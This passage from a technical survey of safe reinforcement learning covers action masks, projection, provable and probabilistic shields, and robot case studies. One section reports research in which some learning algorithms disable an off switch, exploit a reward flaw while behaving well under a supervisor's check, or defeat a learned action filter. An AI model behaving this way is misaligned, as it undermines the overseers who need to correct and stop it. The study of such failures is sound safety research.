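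The box-shaped mask can exclude many safe actions, but this can explain only part of masking's weaker results. Masking did best with TD3, which used the box, and did worse than random replacement with discrete PPO and DQN, which did not use it. The box may have hurt continuous PPO, though the benchmark has no other continuous mask to compare it with. In the discrete tests, random replacement may have helped by making the agents explore more.

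The differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. Masked DQN had a standard deviation of 0.16, more than its gap to random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues write that discrete masking performs well. The two driving studies they cite had mixed results. In one, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In the other, agents with masking and only three discrete actions reached the goal less often than agents with projection and continuous steering. So the benchmark is weak evidence against masks in general.

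The choice of what to learn from sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. The next table shows quadrotor rewards with random replacement.

| Recorded action | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | -0.39 | -0.13 | -0.19 | -0.15 |
| Proposed with penalty | -0.28 | -0.11 | -0.21 | -0.15 |
| Executed | -0.43 | -0.42 | -0.18 | -0.15 |
| Both | -0.36 | -0.38 | -0.21 | -0.16 |

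As expected, recording only the executed action hurt PPO, especially with discrete actions, and made almost no difference to the off-policy algorithms. Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. For discrete PPO with projection, it cut the share of steps needing correction from 46% to 2%. Krasowski and colleagues did not test masking with a penalty.

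The penalty may help less in other tasks. The pendulum and the quadrotor both earn the most reward near the middle of their safe sets, so a penalty for unsafe proposals pushes the agent in the direction it should go anyway. A car trying to reach its exit in heavy traffic may have to drive close to the edge of its safe set.

### Gradients through a projection

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projection can slow learning. In TD3, an actor network outputs an action and a critic network estimates its value. The actor learns by moving its output in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate.

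Suppose the best steering value is 0, but the actor outputs 0.8. Projection turns this into 0.2, and it would do the same to 0.7 or 0.5. A small change in the output has no effect on what the car does, so the agent gets no sign that steering further left would help. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Its effect depends on where the program puts the projection:

- **In the environment:** the critic estimates the value of the proposal. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 0.2 the same value, and the gradient would be zero. A real critic is imperfect, and its errors may leave a slope that moves the actor.
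- **In the policy:** the critic estimates only the value of the executed action, and the gradient passes back through the projection. The projection's derivative is zero above 0.2, so the actor gets no gradient however good or bad the critic is. With several action dimensions, the gradient vanishes only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. With TD3, the two were about equal on the pendulum, but projection in the environment clearly did better on the other three. Several runs with projection in the policy failed to converge. With A2C, a policy gradient algorithm that samples its actions, the two versions make identical updates, so they performed the same.

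The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which restores a slope outside the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic for projection in the policy, which estimates future penalties. Projection in the policy with either this critic or a simpler penalty on the actor's output matched or beat projection in the environment on all four tasks with TD3, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Every remedy made A2C slightly worse in the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles.

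Masks built into the policy largely avoid action aliasing. The box mask turns different proposals into different actions, and for the car its derivative is 0.2 everywhere. The gradient is weaker than without a mask but disappears only if the permitted range shrinks to a single point. A discrete mask gives excluded logits no gradient, but the agent always takes a permitted action and can learn from it unless that action is the only one permitted.

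### Agents that ignore restrictions and agents that avoid them

An agent may also learn to avoid situations in which a program would restrict it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with the modified-action Markov decision process, an extension of the Markov decision process. In this model, the probability of executing an action is a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ of the agent's whole policy and the current state. Their first example is the masked policy, and others include a supervisor who interrupts the agent and damage that makes a robot's movements unreliable. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a causal analysis, makes explicit that the agent observes the state but not the modification when it decides.

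Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, whether or not the agent could execute it. The two versions of Sarsa use a single next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually executed. Evolution strategies try many policies and repeatedly adjust them to increase the total reward.

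In one test, the agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and could either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The real task gave a reward of 2 for completing it and 3 for exploiting the flaw, while the simulated task gave 0 and 1. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and gave the agent a penalty of 3.

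Two further tests used small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

| Algorithm | Behaviour under supervision | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task, try to exploit it and get caught | No | Yes |
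| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulated task and exploits it | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Exploit the real task but behave well in the simulation | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn as if nobody will change their actions, so they leave the off switch alone but also fail to avoid the whisky. The other two algorithms take future modifications into account, so they avoid the whisky but interfere with the off switch. Langlois and Everitt argue that an agent that ignores supervision may be preferable even if it earns less reward, because its attempts to exploit it are visible to the supervisor.

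The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps executing every action in every state, which a permanent mask prevents. If the mask also applies to the value update, as it should, Q-learning accounts for future restrictions. Policy gradient methods with a mask do the same, since they maximise the return the agent actually receives.

Such an agent has a reason to seek states where the mask permits more useful actions. The car, for example, may move into the right-hand lane well before the exit, while there is still a gap, which is what the designers want. But if the agent can influence the information the program uses to compute the mask, it may learn to manipulate that information instead. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

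## Masks for continuous actions in robotics

Many robot actions are continuous. A steering angle can take any value from full left to full right, so a mask can't list every action and remove the forbidden ones. The permitted actions form a region, which is an interval if the robot sets one number, or a shape in several dimensions if it sets several motors at once. Designers could divide each range into steps, but ten settings for each of six joints already make a million actions, and the best torque may lie between two settings.

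### Rescaling an interval

The simplest continuous mask is the rescaling that Krasowski and colleagues use. Without their requirement of a shared midpoint, the car with a vehicle alongside can use its whole permitted interval, from -1 (full left) to 0.2. This interval has its midpoint at -0.4 and extends 0.6 to either side, so the mask turns a proposal $a$ into

$$\tilde a = -0.4 + 0.6\,a$$

Full left stays at -1, full right becomes 0.2, and 0.8 becomes 0.08.

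But a proposal of 0 (straight ahead) now becomes -0.4, although going straight ahead was safe. Once the other vehicle has gone, an output of 0 is straight ahead again. The network has to learn that the same output has different effects in different states. A shared midpoint avoids this particular shift.

For permitted regions that are not boxes, Stolz and colleagues developed three other masks, called the ray, generator and distributional masks.

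### The ray mask

The ray mask pulls every proposal towards the centre $c$ of the permitted region:

$$\tilde a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{permitted}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

The two $\lambda$ values are the distances from the centre, along the line through the proposed action, to the edge of the permitted region and to the edge of the full range.

Take a drone with two rotors, each with a thrust setting from -1 to 1. Raising both settings lifts the drone, and a difference between them tilts it. Suppose the settings may differ by at most 0.4 and must add up to between -0.4 and 1.2. The permitted region is then a tilted rectangle centred on (0.2, 0.2). If the agent proposes (0.8, -0.4), which would tilt the drone too sharply, the mask works as follows:

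1. The line from the centre to the proposal runs in the direction (0.6, -0.6).
2. This line leaves the permitted region at (0.4, 0), a distance of 0.28 from the centre. It leaves the full range at (1, -0.6), a distance of 1.13.
3. The ratio of the distances is 0.25, so the drone executes (0.2, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.6, -0.6) = (0.35, 0.05).

The mask also changes proposals that were already permitted. It turns (0.3, 0.1) into (0.225, 0.175), for instance.

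The effect on the policy gradient is simple. Each proposal leads to a different executed action, so the probability density of the executed action is the density of the proposal times a factor that depends on the region but not on the network's weights. The factor disappears from the derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_m(\tilde a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A program can therefore use the ordinary PPO update, as long as it records the proposed action rather than the executed one. The main added computation is finding where the line leaves the region. For the shapes Stolz and colleagues use, this means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

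*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) modifies the ray mask so that it changes permitted actions less. The hyperbolic version replaces the constant ratio along each line with a curve that is steep near the centre and almost flat outside the region. The table compares both versions with projection.

| Proposal | Projection | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
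|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, -0.4), forbidden | (0.40, 0.00) | (0.35, 0.05) | (0.40, 0.00) |
| (0.3, 0.1), permitted | (0.30, 0.10) | (0.23, 0.18) | (0.29, 0.11) |

Walter and colleagues use simulators that can calculate how a small change in an action changes the reward, so the gradient has to pass through the mask. For the forbidden proposal, the ray mask preserves 25% of the gradient along the line, and projection preserves none. The hyperbolic mask preserves only about 1% because it behaves almost like projection there, so Walter and colleagues combine it with the same distance penalty that helps projection.

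### Zonotopes and the generator mask

A zonotope is a shape built from a centre and a set of arrows called generators. It contains every point reachable from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by its own number between -1 and 1. The drone's tilted rectangle is a zonotope with the generators (0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, -0.2). A third generator pointing in a new direction would make it a hexagon. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centres, so they fit lopsided regions poorly, but computers can add and transform them quickly.

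With the generator mask, the agent chooses the multipliers $\beta$ instead of the action:

$$\tilde a = c + B\beta$$

where the columns of the matrix $B$ are the generators. If the agent picks 0.5 and -1, the drone executes (0.2, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.4) - (0.2, -0.2) = (0.2, 0.6). In this example the first multiplier controls lift and the second controls tilt.

Policies for continuous actions usually draw their output from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, both of which the network can set. The executed action then also follows a normal distribution, with mean $c + B\mu$ and covariance $B\Sigma B^\top$. For the mean, the gradient is

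$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi_m(\tilde a \mid s) = B^\top (B\Sigma B^\top)^{-1}(\tilde a - c - B\mu)$$

If there are as many generators as action dimensions and $B$ has an inverse, this equals the ordinary gradient. With more generators than dimensions, different multipliers can produce the same action, and the formula gives them the same update. (A normal distribution has no limits, so a program also has to clip multipliers beyond -1 or 1, which the formula ignores.)

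Once the program has the zonotope, applying the mask takes only one matrix multiplication per step. But the network has a fixed number of outputs, so the zonotope must have the same number of generators in every state.

### The distributional mask

The distributional mask is the closest counterpart to a mask on discrete actions. It sets the probability density to zero outside the permitted region $\mathcal{A}_s$ and scales up the rest:

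$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{Z_\theta(s)} \ \text{ for } a \in \mathcal{A}_s, \qquad Z_\theta(s) = \int_{\mathcal{A}_s} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,db$$

Unlike the ray and generator masks, it preserves the relative probabilities of permitted actions. Its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_m(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s)$$

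Stolz and colleagues could not compute the gradient of the integral for zonotopes, so in practice they dropped the second term, which leaves naive masking.

The steering example shows the resulting bias. Suppose the policy has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the mask cuts off everything above 0.2. The average executed action is then about -0.18. Even if every action earned a return of 1, the update would pull the mean to the left without the missing term, which would cancel this pull exactly.

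Sampling also requires a lot of computation. The program takes a random walk through the region, repeatedly picking a direction and then a new point along it. Stolz and colleagues use $N^3$ steps for an action with $N$ dimensions, so a robot with six joints needs 216 steps for each action.

### Four simulated tasks

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four tasks. In Seeker, a point moves across a plane to a goal behind a round obstacle. Two quadrotor tasks, in two and three dimensions, require holding a drone steady. Walker2D is a two-legged robot with six motors, whose combined torque is limited to represent a battery's maximum power. The table gives the average return after training, over ten training runs, with higher values being better.

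| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | -71.0 | -0.80 | -1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | -60.2 | -0.25 | -0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | -20.5 | -0.26 | -0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | -0.25 | -0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | -13.7 | -0.23 | -0.66 | not run |
| Permitted share of the full range | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |

All three masks clearly beat unmasked PPO, but on the quadrotors they did no better than replacing forbidden actions at random. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the permitted region is not too small. They base this on Seeker and the quadrotors, but Walker2D is evidence against it, because masking had a large advantage there even though the permitted region was the smallest.

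In Seeker, agents with random replacement often reached the goal during training but then failed in the final test. The test used each policy's most probable action instead of a random sample, so these agents had probably relied on randomness to get around the obstacle.

The Walker2D baseline is misleadingly weak because each episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the power limit. More than 92% of the full action range exceeds that limit, so unmasked agents hardly had time to learn to walk. Without the limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions were within the limit. The mask therefore let agents learn under the limit with little or no loss of return.

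The generator mask did worse than the ray mask on Walker2D, probably because the zonotope had 36 generators, so the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. In early trials with 12 generators, which covered less of the permitted region, it did better than the ray mask.

Training on the 3D quadrotor took 0.5 hours without a mask, 1.5 with the generator mask, 2.0 with the ray mask and 3.1 with the distributional mask. Most of the extra time went into computing the region. On Walker2D, where the region never changes, the generator mask took 0.6 hours and the ray mask 1.0, but the distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours.

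The distributional mask did well in these tests despite its approximate gradient. However, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) found that the same approximation usually hurts learning badly. The paper estimates the missing integral by replacing the region with a box, for which an exact formula exists. On versions of Seeker with several obstacles, PPO and SAC agents with the better estimate learned the task, while those with the old approximation failed or struggled. The exception was PPO on the 2D quadrotor with many-sided regions, where the old approximation did slightly better.

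Different tuning may explain part of this conflict. The 2024 experiments tuned the learning settings separately for each mask, whereas the 2025 experiments tuned them for the unmasked algorithms and reused them with the masks. The later paper also speeds up sampling by drawing ordinary samples until one is permitted and starting the random walk only after 100 failures.

### Regions that are hard to fit or slow to compute

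The generator mask requires the permitted region to be a zonotope, and Stolz and colleagues originally required a convex region for all three masks, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two permitted actions. Many real sets of permitted actions are not convex. For example, a car with an obstacle straight ahead can steer left or right but not go straight, so its permitted steering actions form two separate intervals. A convex mask has to discard one of these intervals, which may be the one that leads to the exit.

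Walter and colleagues show that the ray mask needs only a star-shaped region, in which every permitted point is in a straight line of sight from the centre. This still doesn't cover two separate intervals. The distributional mask can cover them: Stolz and colleagues describe a version that first picks one piece of the region according to its probability and then samples within it. (Their formula for the entropy of such a region is wrong, because it adds up the entropies of the pieces without weighting them by probability. Their experiments didn't use it.)

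Even a convex region usually leaves out some good actions. In the original Seeker task, the program draws a straight line that touches the obstacle at the point nearest the agent and excludes every move across the line, including moves that would pass safely beside the obstacle. On the 2D quadrotor, boxes fitted so badly that the program often found no permitted box.

A tighter region keeps more good actions but takes longer to compute, and a moving robot needs a new one at every step. Stolz and colleagues assume that a suitable region is available and say that obtaining one is a major challenge in practice.

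### A ray mask on robot arms

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, applied a ray mask to real robot arms. An action is a small change in the angles of the arm's joints. Obstacles have no simple shape in terms of joint angles, so the program finds the region by trial:

1. It samples 1,024 joint positions within reach of the next step and checks each for collisions in a simulator.
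2. If too many collide, it cuts away the parts of the region where they lie and samples again, for up to 12 rounds.
3. Once the region passes a statistical test, the ray mask shrinks the proposed movement towards the arm's current position.
4. If no region passes in time, a fallback steers the arm to the middle of the last region it tried, away from obstacles.

The mask shrinks each movement towards the current position, so it slows the arm without changing its direction. If only half of the largest allowed step is free in some direction, the mask halves every movement in that direction, including short ones that were already safe.

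Beaudin and colleagues added the mask to policies already trained by imitation learning. In simulation, an arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. It succeeded in 73% of episodes without protection, 66% with the mask and 53% with RAIL, an earlier safety method. The share of time steps in collision fell from 31% without protection to 0.8% with RAIL and 0.04% with the mask (0.02% in the paper's text). The fallback was active for only about 4% of steps, but when the researchers made the arm stop instead, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

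On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the policy without the mask hit something in all 25 runs and completed the task in 13. With the mask, it had no collisions and completed the task in 11 runs, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The masked runs failed because the policy kept moving the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback kept moving it away. The mask clearly reduced collisions, though 25 runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of around 10%. The difference of two successes is too small to measure the mask's effect on the success rate.

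### Robots that choose among discrete placements

Robots that assemble or stack objects often use ordinary discrete masks. The planner chooses where the next piece goes, and separate software moves the arm. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), for example, builds physical constraints into a mask for a Q-learning agent that solves a block puzzle with a robot arm.

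In *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained agents to plan Lego structures brick by brick. A large base plate can have more than a million possible placements. Their mask permits a placement only if the brick lies within the target shape, doesn't overlap another brick, is in stock and has room to be inserted from above or below. The program then solves equations for the forces between the bricks to check that the structure will stand. It doesn't use a physics simulator, because Liu and colleagues know of none that models Lego connections reliably.

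The table shows how many of 280 test shapes had a plan that worked with real bricks, depending on what the mask checked.

| Checks in the mask | Shapes completed |
|---|---|
| None, with penalties instead | 0 |
| Target shape, overlap and stock | 52 |
| The same, plus room for insertion | 74 |
| The same, plus a connected path to the ground | 236 |
| Force calculation instead of the path check | 280 |

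Agents with the weaker masks also learned to finish their structures during training, but many of the structures would have collapsed in reality, because an agent can only learn to satisfy the physics that its mask and rewards represent.

The full mask alone was not enough either. A search program using the same mask completed only 232 shapes. On the hardest set, every brick it placed was valid, but it often got stuck. The mask checks only the next structure, so the agent has to learn which valid placements lead to dead ends. Computing the mask takes about 0.2 seconds per step, which is fast enough for placing bricks but would be far too slow for balancing a drone.

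People built the planned structures by hand, and a two-armed robot built a Lego tap. For the robot, the mask also checked that the grippers had enough space and that the structure could withstand the force of pressing a brick into place. This shows that the plans can work on hardware but does not give a success rate for robots.

*Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a learned mask for stacking boxes on a pallet. The boxes differ in weight and stiffness, so a fully supported heavy box can still crush a soft one beneath it. Hand-written rules about supported area don't account for this. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Task Planners for Robotic Palletization* (2024) had already trained a network as a mask, but used such rules to collect the first data.

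Zhang and colleagues train the mask and the policy together, starting from randomly initialized networks. During training, a physics simulator rebuilds selected pallets and tests the next box at every position, and the results become labels for the mask network. The program keeps every case that ended in a collapse and a tenth of the others, so the training data includes many of the mask network's mistakes.

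The agent selects one of five waiting boxes, one of six orientations and one of 625 positions, so there are 18,750 possible actions. If the mask rejects the chosen position, the program uses the nearest permitted one, so this step is a projection rather than a mask. The table shows the share of the available space that the boxes filled in simulation.

| Method | Space filled |
|---|---|
| No mask | 18% |
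| Rule-based mask | 26% |
| Learned mask, random position | 41% |
| Learned mask, random box | 53% |
| Learned mask, trained policy | 68% |

Even with random positions, agents with the learned mask filled more than twice as much space as agents without a mask. The full method placed all 40 boxes in 65% of episodes. About 1% of episodes ended in a collapse, and 34% ended because the mask contained no stable position for the selected box.

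The researchers also trained a policy and a mask for a real arm, which stacked nine boxes without a collapse and filled 70% of the space. A planner trained with the rule-based mask failed after five boxes because it put a heavy box on a soft one. In both trials, printed tags gave the program each box's size, density and softness, so the mask did not depend on a camera's estimate of them.

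## What a safety mask guarantees, and on what assumptions

The learned pallet mask still let about 1% of episodes end in a collapse. A mask can do better if every action it allows is proven safe, not just predicted to be. The proof is short, but it depends on several assumptions about the world, any of which can be false.

### Verified actions and verified states

Krasowski and colleagues begin with the safe states, which are those that meet the designers' specification, such as "no collision". A safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ returns 1 if a program has verified action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. A safety mask uses $\varphi$ as its rule for zeros and ones, so the permitted set contains exactly the verified actions. An action can be safe without having passed the check, which gives three nested sets:

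$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}$$

The verified actions must be a subset of the truly safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. The verification function may exclude a safe action (a false block), but it must never allow an unsafe one (a false permit).

A function that always returned 0 would meet this condition and be useless, so the agent also needs something it can do. Call a state verified if it is safe and has at least one verified action. The function may return 1 only if every state that the action could lead to is itself verified. The guarantee then follows by induction:

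1. The agent starts in a verified state, so it has at least one verified action.
2. In any verified state, the mask permits only verified actions, so the agent takes one of them.
3. Every state that this action could lead to is verified, so the next state is safe and again has a verified action.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, so the agent never leaves the verified states.

The argument does not depend on the agent's policy, so it holds even for an untrained network that picks actions at random or one trained on a badly chosen reward.

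For episodes of fixed length, Krasowski and colleagues require only that the last state be safe, even if no verified action exists there. A car could then finish an episode at full speed one metre from a wall. If the car has to keep driving, the designers need a control invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the agent can always remain within.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Every half second it chooses between "keep speed" and "brake". Its stopping distance is

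$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 8} = \frac{400}{16} = 25 \text{ m}$$

and it covers 10 m in half a second at full speed. A state is verified if the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance.

With 40 m to go, keeping speed leaves 30 m, which is enough to stop, so the mask permits both actions. With 30 m to go, keeping speed would leave 20 m, which is too short to stop, so the mask permits only braking. The table shows a car that keeps its speed once and then brakes for as long as it has to.

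| Distance left | Speed | Distance left after keeping speed | Distance needed to stop from that speed | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 30 m | 25 m | Both |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 20 m | 25 m | Brake |
| 21 m | 16 m/s | 13 m | 16 m | Brake |
| 14 m | 12 m/s | 8 m | 9 m | Brake |
| 9 m | 8 m/s | 5 m | 4 m | Both |

Now suppose the mask only checks for a collision in the next half second. It lets the car keep its speed at 30 m from the obstacle and again at 20 m, where even full braking can't prevent a crash. At 10 m it permits only braking, which leaves the car 1 m from the obstacle at 16 m/s. Both actions now end in a collision, so the permitted set is empty and the car is in a stuck state. The car crashes even though the mask never permitted an action that caused an immediate collision.

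Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways of looking further ahead. One is to compute a control invariant set in advance, then check only whether the next state lies inside it. The water tank shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues works this way. The other is to predict, at every step, what would happen if the agent took the action and then followed a fallback plan, such as braking to a standstill. The action passes if the whole sequence is safe and ends in a state where the agent can remain safely.

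### Premises that can fail

The 8 m/s² figure is an assumption about the tyres and the road. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 m. A mask that still uses 8 m/s² will let the car keep its speed at 40 m, and full braking after that ends in a collision at 10 m/s.

Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, meaning one whose predictions cover everything the real system might do. The model can be much simpler than reality if it includes a disturbance large enough to cover the difference. If a disturbance has no upper limit, a hard guarantee is generally impossible. Engineers can check the model against recordings, but this shows only that it covers the recorded behavior. Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues survey, add a monitor that compares candidate models with recent transitions while the system runs. Their proof still requires at least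 one of these models to be correct at all times.

The obstacle in the example was also stationary, but another driver might cut in 15 m ahead and stop, leaving the car with no safe action. A mask that allowed for every such manoeuvre would hardly ever let the car move, and someone could still run into it while it was parked. Designers therefore often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety, which does not count collisions that other agents make unavoidable. This seems a reasonable compromise, and lane-change systems could hardly do without it, but the proof then guarantees only that the car will not be at fault in a collision.

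The program must also know the state to within a fixed error. If the measured distance could be wrong by 2 m and the speed by 1 m/s, a measured 40 m and 20 m/s might really be 38 m and 21 m/s. Keeping speed would then leave 27.5 m, and the car would need almost 27.6 m to stop, so the mask must exclude keeping speed. With a known limit on the error, the proof still holds, but the mask removes some actions that it would allow if the measurements were exact. If a camera misses the obstacle, the error has no useful bound and the proof doesn't apply.

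The guarantee also depends on the fallback being safe. Standing still is safe enough for most cars on most roads, but not on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Where obstacles move, a place that is safe now may not be safe in ten seconds. The agent must also start in a verified state. If someone switches the mask on when a car travelling at 20 m/s is 20 m from the obstacle, the mask has no safe action to permit.

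Finally, the check has to finish in time. A car at 20 m/s travels 4 m during a calculation that takes 0.2 seconds. If the measured distance is 38 m, keeping speed appears to leave 28 m but leaves only 24 m, which is too little. The designers can include a known delay in the model, but some checks take far too long for that. Krasowski and colleagues put the limit for one exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, at about four state dimensions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at six. Faster methods approximate the safe set and exclude more safe actions.

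A verified fallback also helps when the current check fails or runs late. If half a second ago the program verified "keep speed, then brake to a stop", the car can carry out the rest of that plan. Programs can also do most of the computation in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) compute a shield from a model that leaves out everything that affects only the reward. In their tests, which included the arcade game Pac-Man, this model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one, and the finished shield was a lookup table.

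### Shields that accept some risk

The masks described so far exclude any action that might lead to disaster, however small the probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a strict shield may block most actions. In some environments no policy is perfectly safe. A probabilistic shield instead permits actions whose risk is low enough.

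Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, if the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking it. Their shield permits every action with a risk of at most $\lambda$. They prove that if the agent starts in a state with a permitted action and never gets stuck, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

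$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

A permitted action has at least a $1-\lambda$ chance of leading to a safe state. Since the agent never gets stuck, that state also has a permitted action, so each step multiplies the probability of still being safe by at least $1-\lambda$.

| Steps | Bound for $\lambda = 0.01$ | Bound for $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
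| 300 | 95% | 26% |

For a car that chooses an action twice a second, 30 steps take 15 seconds. To keep the bound below 1% for an hour of driving, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.0000014.

This is a worst case, and a careful policy can do much better. But the bound can't be tightened in general, even with a longer lookahead. Suppose an agent has one safe action and one that causes a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. The shield permits the risky action because it calculates the risk as if the agent will act safely afterwards. It repeats this calculation at every step, so the agent can take the risky action every time.

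### Absolute and relative limits

A risk limit that is the same in every state can leave the agent with no permitted action, even when its perception is perfect. For example, if the safest available action has a 5% risk, a shield with a 1% limit blocks every action.

The shield may also lead the agent into such a state. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of leading to a state where every action has a risk of 1.01%, and otherwise leads somewhere perfectly safe. The action's risk is just under 1%, so the shield permits it, and an agent that takes it almost certainly gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck after a permitted action can come arbitrarily close to 1. They suggest that the system could stop or hand control to a person when the agent is stuck, and that designers should measure how often this happens before deployment. Changing the limit or the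 number of steps the shield looks ahead can make stuck states rarer.

Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

$$\delta \times \text{risk of the action} \le \text{risk of the safest action}$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent can't get stuck. The table compares the two kinds of limit for a car that can brake or change lane.

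| Situation | Risk of braking | Risk of changing lane | Permitted with a limit of 1% | Permitted with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0 | 0.1% | Both | Brake |
| Dense traffic | 0.8% | 1.5% | Brake | Both |
| Load falls from a lorry | 40% | 70% | Neither | Both |

The relative limit is strict where the car is already safe and lenient where it is in danger. It also does not bound the total risk, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. A designer could instead use an absolute limit and fall back on the safest action when no action meets it. The car would then always have an allowed action, but the bound would no longer hold once the car reached a state where it needed the fallback.

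Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot, in general, both keep total risk within a chosen limit and leave alone every policy that already stays within it. Their example amounts to a fork where chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. Each branch has a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action on only one branch is within the limit. To leave all such policies alone, a shield must permit the disastrous action on each branch, but an agent that takes it on both is certain to fail.

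The shield observes only the branch the agent is on, so it needs an assumption about the other. Heck and colleagues test two simple assumptions. An optimistic shield is based on the safest possible behaviour elsewhere, so at the fork it permits disaster on both branches. In their experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A pessimistic shield is based on the worst possible behaviour elsewhere, so it permits disaster on neither branch. It is safe, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk.

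Their third design allows only one fixed set of compatible policies, for example by permitting disaster only on the left. It is as safe as the pessimistic shield and permits more. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from records of what agents have tried, and these shields were significantly more permissive than the other safe shields they tested. The main drawback is that a permissive shield may need a very large set of records, because what it permits depends on the agent's whole history.

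### Robust shields for unknown probabilities

All these calculations require the probability of each outcome, which designers often have to estimate. If an action has caused no crashes in 100 trials, its observed crash rate is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its risk extends to 3.6%. With no crashes in 10 trials the interval extends to 31%, and with none in 20,000 it extends to about 0.02%.

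Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such intervals instead of single estimates:

1. A program tries every action in every state of a simulator many times and computes an interval for the probability of each outcome. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true values at once.
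2. For each action, the program assumes the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow.
3. The agent starts with a violation budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designers accept. Whenever it acts, it divides the budget among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets, under the most dangerous probabilities, may not exceed the current one.
4. The agent trains with PPO and may choose only actions and budgets that meet this condition.

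At the fork, the agent has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. The agent can therefore follow either of the two acceptable policies, as long as it commits to an assignment before it knows which way it will go. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which covers shields that observe only the agent's actions and action probabilities.

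Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe for any probabilities within the intervals. Under further conditions, the best return available with the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the intervals narrow.

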